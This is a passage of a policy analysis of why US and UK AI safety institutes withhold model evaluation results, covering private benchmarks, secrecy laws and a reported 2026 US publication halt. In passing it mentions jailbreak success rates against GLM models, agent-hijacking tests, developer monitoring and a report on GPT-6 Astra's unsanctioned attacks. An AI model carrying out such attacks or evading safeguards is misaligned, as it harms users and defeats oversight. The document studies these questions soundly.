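### Missing questions, methods and answers

The institutes usually describe their private tests without releasing them. In May 2026, CAISI said it planned to release an in-depth description of PortBench, its private software test. Two months later, its report on GLM-5.2 still described the test in two sentences.

That report also used a private test of agent hijacking. CAISI described the simulated office where the agents worked, including its emails, calendar and documents, but not the attacks its own software had generated.

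CAISI disclosed even less about biology. For its test of hacking safeguards, it gave the number of requests (30) and the kinds of activity they covered. It described its biology test only as "select sensitive biological queries", without giving their number or subjects. The test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so officials couldn't learn from it whether GLM-5.2's answers would help anyone make a weapon.

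The institutes don't always name their methods either. In the Sonnet report, one technique for getting past the model's safeguards appears under the heading "Known Attack #1". CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and reported results for the most effective one without naming it in the text.

### How many evaluations stay unpublished?

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, was about new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

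By that date, the centre had published five main reports on named models. The number of unpublished evaluations depends on how they are counted.

| Way of counting | Published by 5 May 2026 | Unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each report counts once | 5 | At least 36 |
| Each tested model counts once, so the first DeepSeek report counts as three | 7 | At least 34 |
| Only models tested under an agreement with the developer count | 2 | At least 39 |

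The last row may be closest to what NIST meant, because NIST gave the figure right after explaining that its agreements with developers allow testing before release, testing after release and other research. CAISI needed no agreement to test DeepSeek's models, so those evaluations may not be part of the total. By any of these counts, CAISI had published less than a fifth of its evaluations.

The centre published three more reports by December, all on Chinese models. The last was its assessment of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues date to 17 September.

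Some of the unpublished work has become public in other ways. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had given US AISI early access to its o3 model for hacking and biology tests. It also said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

CAISI has no separate public report on Mythos Preview, but its public report on GLM-5.2 includes Mythos Preview's scores on nine benchmarks. Some of an evaluation's results can therefore be public even if the evaluation is not on the published list.

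### Different reasons call for different omissions

An institute may want to protect a developer's business, avoid helping criminals, keep government secrets or stop developers from training on its tests. Each aim requires it to leave out something different.

| Reason | What to leave out | What the institute can still publish | When the reason ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial secrets | Launch plans, special versions, details of the model's design | Most scores, once the model is on sale | When the information becomes public or loses its value |
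| Misuse | Working jailbreaks, and which dangerous questions the model answers correctly | A general finding that the safeguards failed | When the developer fixes the problem, if it can |
| National security | Tests based on intelligence, and agencies' views of a threat | Results on public tests | When the government declassifies the information |
| Unspoiled tests | Tasks and answers | Scores and a description of the test | When the institute retires the test |

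Releasing PortBench's tasks would spoil the test, but keeping them private doesn't protect the companies whose models were tested. CAISI could have protected those companies by withholding the scores.

The reasons also apply differently to open-weight models. Hiding a jailbreak for GLM-5.2 does little to prevent misuse, because users can remove its refusals anyway. The case is stronger for hiding evidence that such a model can give accurate help with a biological weapon, because nobody can recall the weights.

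National security can justify the widest omissions, which are also the hardest for outsiders to check. NIST said that CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across government may take part. The evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies.

Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read records of o1's hacking attempts in 2024 and gave opinions on how its strengths and limitations might matter in real attacks. US AISI and UK AISI mention this review in their description of the method, but their report has no separate section for the specialists' conclusions.

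### Who decides about a closed model?

The developer decides first, because it chooses whether to give an institute an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. In August 2024, US AISI signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presented them as the basis for formal collaboration on research, testing and evaluation. CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan.

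NIST's May 2026 announcement doesn't mention whether a developer can review a report, ask for cuts or prevent publication. The two reports from 2024 show only that the institutes shared initial findings with the developers before release. That would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a chance to object, but it doesn't prove they had a veto.

OpenAI described its terms for testers in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Results from testing before release are covered by a non-disclosure agreement or need OpenAI's approval before publication. Testers who work independently on the released model can publish without approval. OpenAI includes excerpts from some testers' reports in its system cards and makes the final decision on what to include. It shows testers any summary of their work before publishing it.

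OpenAI named both government institutes among its testers, along with private groups such as METR, but it described the publication terms for all of them together. A government may have negotiated better terms.

A developer can also influence an institute without a formal veto. Developers grant access voluntarily, so testers may worry that publishing something embarrassing will lose them access to the next model. The published reports don't show whether this worry has ever led an institute to leave something out.

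Officials above an institute can stop publication too. By November 2026, the American centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

### Are foreign models' profiles fuller?

Developers have much less control over what people publish about open-weight models, because testers don't need the developer to grant access. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in their simulated tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a short note and a detailed report on the same model on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞.

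CAISI's profiles of Chinese models cover more subjects than the 2024 reports on American ones. They include censorship, cost and adoption, though not every report covers all three. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI even noted that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and that its market value had grown from $7 billion at its stock market listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

The 2024 reports cover fewer subjects in more detail. They list individual hacking tasks and include US AISI's biology scores. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes general science tests but has no separate section on biology skills. Since the end of 2024, CAISI has profiled only Chinese models.

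Closed weights can't fully explain this difference, because UK AISI has published profiles of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which are both closed. CAISI could also test a publicly sold American model without special access, as the institutes did with their reference models in 2024, at least in subjects that safeguards rarely affect. The AI Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models probably explains more of the imbalance than the need for permission does.

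### What does the law protect?

Several laws restrict what governments can disclose about companies, or let them refuse requests for it.

| Law | What it protects | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets and certain other business information that federal officials learn through their work | No time limit |
| Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone outside it | No fixed limit, as long as the information still qualifies |
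| US law on cooperative research agreements | A partner's confidential information, and research results that would count as confidential if the partner had supplied them | No fixed limit for the partner's information; up to five years for the results |
| UK Freedom of Information Act | Information given in confidence, trade secrets, commercial interests, national security, and information from security bodies | The commercial exemption ends after 30 years; the others have no fixed limit |
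| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Confidential business information, trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests | No time limit, but authorities must delete data they no longer need |

These laws protect a developer's documents more clearly than an institute's test scores. Suppose Anthropic gives CAISI an unreleased model and a note explaining how it works. The note comes from a company and would probably qualify for Exemption 4. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

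CAISI's own staff produce the scores. Exemption 4 requires that information be "obtained from a person", and American courts have generally not treated information that the government generates as meeting that requirement unless releasing it would reveal what a company had supplied. A score for a secret model might reveal such information, but the case for withholding a score is much weaker when anyone can buy the model.

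The law on cooperative research agreements could fill this gap, because it lets a federal laboratory protect some results for up to five years even though its own staff helped produce them. That is far longer than most model scores stay useful to a competitor.

It is unclear whether the developers' agreements qualify. NIST used the term for a deal between CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined, but called the 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding. The name may not matter, because the legal definition depends on what each side contributes to the research.

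Exemption 4 only lets an agency refuse a request. The Trade Secrets Act makes unauthorised disclosure a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the official's job. A company can also sue to stop an agency from releasing its information. But if the company consents to publication, these laws needn't prevent a report.

American law gives Z.ai almost no protection against a report like the one on GLM-5.2, because CAISI received nothing from the company in confidence. CAISI can therefore more easily publish a profile of a foreign open-weight model than one of an unreleased American model.

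British officials must weigh the public interest before they use the exemptions for commercial interests or national security. They don't have to apply that test to information from security bodies such as GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The exemption for information given in confidence covers only what the government received from someone else, so UK AISI's own scores may fall outside it, as they might under the American rule.

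Article 78 binds the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the EU AI Act. It doesn't restrict American or British institutes acting under their own laws. It would matter if the Commission evaluated a general-purpose model under the Act and wanted to publish the results.

No well-known ruling applies any of these laws to a government's evaluation of a named AI model. The closest American dispute is about the government's testing framework. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later refused to hand over key documents.

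### What can a reader infer from silence?

A missing result is informative if the institute withholds some kinds of results more often than others. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a model did alarmingly well on a biology test. The institute withholds 90% of alarming results and 30% of ordinary ones, and its report on this model has no biology results. The chance that the result was alarming is now

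(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If the institute never published biology results, the chance would stay at 20%. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both Sonnet and o1, so readers could infer little about either model from the omission. An institute that doesn't want its omissions to reveal anything should decide what to leave out before it sees the results.

The report on Sonnet had a safeguards section, but the one on o1 a month later did not. This was probably because the institutes had received a version of o1 without all the protections planned for the public one, so tests of its safeguards would have shown little about the product. An analyst at Anthropic might instead have suspected that OpenAI's safeguards had failed badly. OpenAI later gave UK AISI an early version of o3's safeguards to test.

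CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro included ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but its report on GLM-5.2 did not. CAISI did not count an unpublished ARC-AGI-2 score toward GLM-5.2's overall rating. It said it had used 15 benchmarks for the rating, and the report's appendix names exactly 15 capability benchmarks, none of them ARC-AGI-2. The report doesn't explain why CAISI dropped the test.

CAISI also left Mythos Preview out of the safeguard tests in the GLM-5.2 report, though it gave the model's capability scores. It ran those tests on the versions available to the general public, and Mythos Preview had no such version, so the omission doesn't suggest a bad result.

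Developers' omissions can reveal more than CAISI's, because a company such as DeepSeek can choose which benchmarks to report after seeing its scores. A gap in CAISI's table for V4 Pro would be weaker evidence of a bad result, since CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance. That commitment didn't cover whether to publish a report.

The wording of a report can also show that unpublished work exists. In July 2026, UK AISI called its comparison of open-weight and closed models its "first public analysis" of the gap between them. A reader could guess that it had done private analyses, and UK AISI confirmed this by giving the range from its internal tests in 2025.

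Removing something after publication can draw attention to it. Six days after NIST announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had taken the details down. NIST's later list of the centre's posts has no entry for the agreements between the DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports. A rival could see that the announcement had been removed, but couldn't tell from its removal whether the agreements had changed.

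## Why did the United States stop publishing, and what are the arguments?

In June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI published three more over the next 100 days, all on Chinese models, but it hadn't published another by early December.

### The executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The process includes a threshold above which the NSA's director can designate a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30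 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The order doesn't mention CAISI or its public reports. It names CAISI's parent, NIST, only as one of the offices that the three agencies should consult. The agencies can share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for telling the public.

The order didn't require CAISI to stop publishing, but no rule seems to have obliged it to publish results for American models either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing. Officials could probably stop such reports without changing any rule.

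### The instruction to stop

The *Journal*'s story appeared on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

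Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says another company had apparently warned the department of a loophole in the models' restrictions that foreign adversaries could exploit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but that the tests had little influence on the outcome. CAISI published no assessment of either model, so outsiders couldn't compare the government's decision with its own evidence.

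On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

CAISI (2026) then released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after finishing it. The summary doesn't mention the reported pause. CAISI's joint assessment with UK AISI, which found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking, followed on 23 July.

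### The framework and the lawsuit

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for voluntary testing but wouldn't disclose its contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration had classified the benchmarks and thresholds, though not the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The same day, five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter asking how it was limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). The letter was a response to the government's actions against AI companies and wasn't specifically about CAISI's reports.

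Ten days later, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was more direct. He asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to give, by 1 September, the specific justification for blocking the reports, removing two of CAISI's directors and taking down the details of its testing agreements. Khanna also quoted the Kimi K3 assessment, so he can't have thought that CAISI had stopped publishing altogether.

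By then, the nonprofit Protect Democracy was seeking the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Hale (2026) reported its lawsuit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't released the framework.

The government soon handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus found little beyond confirmation that Kratsios and another White House technology official had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information. The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads.

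The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News on 8 November, that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to also report informally to a White House office.

### What did the halt cover?

The instruction isn't public, but later reports rule out a complete and lasting ban. CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 in July, on Kimi K3 six days later and on GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It had published three profiles in the 252 days between its first DeepSeek report and the *Journal*'s story. CAISI was publishing on Chinese models more than twice as fast after the reported halt as before it.

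The halt may have applied only to American models. The record fits that explanation, but it also fits CAISI's earlier practice, since CAISI hadn't published a profile of an American model since December 2024. Officials may instead have imposed a general pause and lifted it by mid-July, or approved each report separately. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which would have given officials a reason to make exceptions for them.

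Despite the ban on profiles of American models, the GLM-5.2 assessment in July included scores for one of them, Mythos Preview. The Kimi K3 report left the leading American models unnamed, but nobody has publicly connected that choice to the White House's instruction.

The AP story is harder to interpret. It appeared 52 days after the GLM-5.3 assessment, and CAISI had gone at least four months without publishing a profile earlier in the year, so the silence alone would be weak evidence of a new ban. The centre had also lost staff and had no permanent director, so it may have had trouble producing reports. But AP reported that publication had stopped, and NIST's list of the centre's reports since September is consistent with that.

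The censorship results that Khanna complained about were already missing from the DeepSeek V4 Pro report on 1 May, more than a month before the reported halt. The AI Action Plan specifically tells CAISI to publish such results "as appropriate", but CAISI left them out while it continued to publish results on hacking, the subject that most worried officials.

### The reported reason

According to Gizmodo, the *Journal* linked the halt to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. In November, the White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

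None of the officials in these accounts cited what rival companies or foreign states might learn from the reports. The order comes closest, with a general policy of protecting American ingenuity and intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the policy also protects "technological advantages". Reading a test score that the government chose to publish isn't theft, though publishing the score could reduce a technological advantage.

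The administration had shown concern about foreigners in other ways. In June the Commerce Department restricted their access to Anthropic's models, and in July officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling American models. Both actions were about people using a model, which can reveal much more than reading its scores.

Rivalry within the government is another plausible explanation, though no official has confirmed it. The *Journal* described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Keeping CAISI quiet would have prevented it from publishing results that conflicted with the new group's.

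### The case for secrecy

Cairncross helped stop the reports but doesn't seem to have defended the decision publicly. The arguments for secrecy therefore come mostly from the order, reported concerns about misuse, and points that supporters of publication have conceded.

A report on hacking ability could help a criminal choose a model, and may show how many attempts or how much computing power an attack is likely to need. This worry applies most to open-weight models, but CAISI stopped reporting on restricted American models while still publishing reports on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. That made little sense if the aim was to prevent misuse. Defenders can also use the reports to prepare, as UK AISI's advice on Mythos Preview showed.

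The case for secrecy is stronger for the NSA's tests. Tasks based on real operations could show a foreign government which weaknesses the NSA knows about. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also try to keep its model just below it, though it would have less reason to while the reviews are voluntary. These are good reasons to hide the tasks and the threshold, but not the results on public benchmarks such as ExploitBench, or even on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI already keeps private.

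Developers may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they know the results will stay private. The order lets them request confidentiality, intellectual property protection and limits on disclosure. The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary testing could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that developers that do take part could face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

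UK AISI's experience is evidence against this worry. It published detailed results for Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic still gave the institute a newer checkpoint within a month. Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Publication doesn't seem to have ended the relationship, although some developers might have shared more if UK AISI published less.

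In his letter, Budd accepted part of the security argument. He supported the NSA's involvement and warned that adversaries could steal technology or sabotage American systems through poisoned training data and malicious prompts. None of those attacks depends on CAISI's scores. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a government store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could itself become a target. Classifying the data may make it harder to steal, but the government would still collect it in one place.

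The argument about competitors is probably better than any that officials have made. The GLM-5.2 report showed Anthropic's rivals how Mythos Preview performed on tests they couldn't run. But that is a reason to omit a few columns from a table, not to withhold everything about a Chinese model.

### The case for publication

Senator Budd's office argues that other evaluators can build on CAISI's open findings, and that CAISI helps companies and independent groups understand the newest models. Budd also values its public comparisons of American and Chinese models, and its warnings about DeepSeek's security, because businesses can use them when they choose a supplier.

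An opponent could reply that these researchers don't need the government. Budd describes a healthy field of private benchmarking organisations, and METR and Epoch AI also publish comparisons. But private groups usually can't test a restricted model with its safeguards off unless the developer agrees, so they are better replacements for CAISI's reports on Chinese models than for its results on American ones.

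Published tests also let the public check what developers claim. ABC News compares AI testing with the government's car-crash tests, whose results regulators publish. Trump asked AI companies in September to do "tremendous self-policing", and his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them. Without government results, people have to rely more on the companies' own accounts, such as DeepSeek's flattering description of V4 Pro.

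The comparison with cars works best for a model on general sale. A carmaker can buy a competitor's car and crash it, so a public crash test tells the company little that it couldn't find out itself. With a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, which OpenAI couldn't buy, it is harder to check the developer's claims publicly without also informing its competitors.

Just Security also argues on diplomatic grounds that restrictions on Chinese models need public evidence. Lutnick had already used CAISI's first DeepSeek report to promote American AI.

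Publishing reports on named models carries risks for the government. Z.ai could put CAISI's praise for GLM-5.2 in an advertisement. If the government publishes while America is clearly ahead and stops when the gap narrows, foreign readers may take its silence as a sign that America has lost its lead.

Critics told AP that officials might alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't check an official's statement against the original results. Others argued that working more closely with the White House could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which it could do while still publishing.

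Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She was talking about the framework for reviewing models, not test scores. Her argument is strongest where the government uses tests to decide who can have a model, as it may have done with Fable 5. It is weaker for a report that only compares models, because such a report gives officials less power to abuse.

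Secrecy can also favour some competitors over others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, which open-source developers had largely been unable to preview. A large company that had read a draft could prepare for the tests while a smaller one had to guess what they were. Secrecy about results could have a similar effect. The order doesn't specify whether a developer that receives a classified assessment will see only its own model's scores. If it also sees its competitors' scores, secrecy would give a few companies better competitive intelligence than a public report gives everyone.

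### What does an American halt keep from a rival?

An American halt alone can't hide much about American models, because other governments and the developers also publish results. Between 9 June and 2 December, governments published at least six documents with findings on American models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 was one, and the joint report on Kimi K3 was another. The other four came from Britain or Japan alone:

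- UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models in July
- UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in September
- Japan's exploit-writing tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in October
- UK AISI's December report on how well developers can monitor their models, which covered Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra

The developers' documents would also lose little. Transformer reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. A rival reading those cards in July was already learning more from British government tests than from American ones.

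The table shows what a rival could still find out if CAISI published nothing.

| What the rival wants to know | Where it can look |
| --- | --- |
| How well Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol write exploits | OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.6 |
| How often a leading American model can take over a simulated network | UK AISI's reports, for the models it covers |
| How good a Chinese open-weight model is | Its own tests, once the weights are out |
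| How far China is behind in hacking | UK AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates |
| How far China is behind across CAISI's five subjects | Other organisations' estimates, which use different tests |
| How a restricted American model scores on PortBench | Nowhere |
| How a model does on the NSA's classified tests | Nowhere, whether or not CAISI publishes |

The PortBench results are the clearest example of information that a halt would protect. Without the GLM-5.2 report, OpenAI wouldn't have known how Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on this private test. But it is only one test, and its results appeared five weeks after the reported instruction to stop.

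Reports on Chinese models that leave out American models' scores reveal no secrets of competing American companies. Stopping those reports would mostly deprive buyers, defenders and allied governments of information. Z.ai and Moonshot would lose a free audit, but they could pay for their own tests.

A halt that also covered UK AISI and the developers would protect more. UK AISI depends on voluntary access to unreleased American models, so American developers could limit what it learns, or agree to testing only if the results stayed private. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to publish less in their system cards, but they have commercial reasons not to, because customers want evidence that a model is good and that someone has tested its safeguards.

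### Middle courses

The government could classify sensitive details and publish a summary. CAISI's web page on GLM-5.2 is close to an example of this. In a few sentences, it matches GLM-5.2 to older American models and sums up its safeguards. Mythos Preview's individual scores appear only in the full assessment.

That page alone would be quite useful to a buyer or security manager. CAISI would also need to remove or simplify its chart of the most capable American and Chinese models, because a competitor could estimate overall scores from it. With these details withheld, readers would have less evidence with which to check CAISI's conclusions.

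Budd wants the NSA and CAISI to work together. CAISI could run public benchmarks and publish the results while the NSA handled classified hacking tests. But publishing "to the extent possible" would leave the decision about what to release with the officials who reportedly stopped the reports. The order's own compromise, sharing assessments with developers and researchers, has the same weakness. Budd reads it as letting the NSA's director decide when to share them. The wording seems to let the director decide which models are covered, but it is less clear about who decides what to share.

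Joint reports with allies, such as the Kimi K3 assessment, are another option. An article in Just Security proposes making them a standing arrangement among close partners, with possible help from institutes in countries such as India, Israel and the Netherlands. Its author, who was leading AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that indecision among Commerce Department leaders delayed the results for months. CAISI's first public report on R1 came out in September 2025, about eight months after the model. Agreeing on a timetable with a partner could make such a delay more embarrassing, and a partner with its own results could publish them alone.

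The White House could also release the testing framework while keeping the benchmarks and thresholds classified. Constantin reported that the framework wasn't classified, so this would require less declassification than publishing the NSA's results. Smaller developers could learn how to take part, and the public could learn who makes the decisions, without anyone seeing a model's score.

Congress could take some of these choices away from the White House. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, making it harder for a future administration to close or sideline the centre. But to keep the reports coming, lawmakers would probably also need to require the centre to publish its results, and to specify the grounds on which officials could withhold one.
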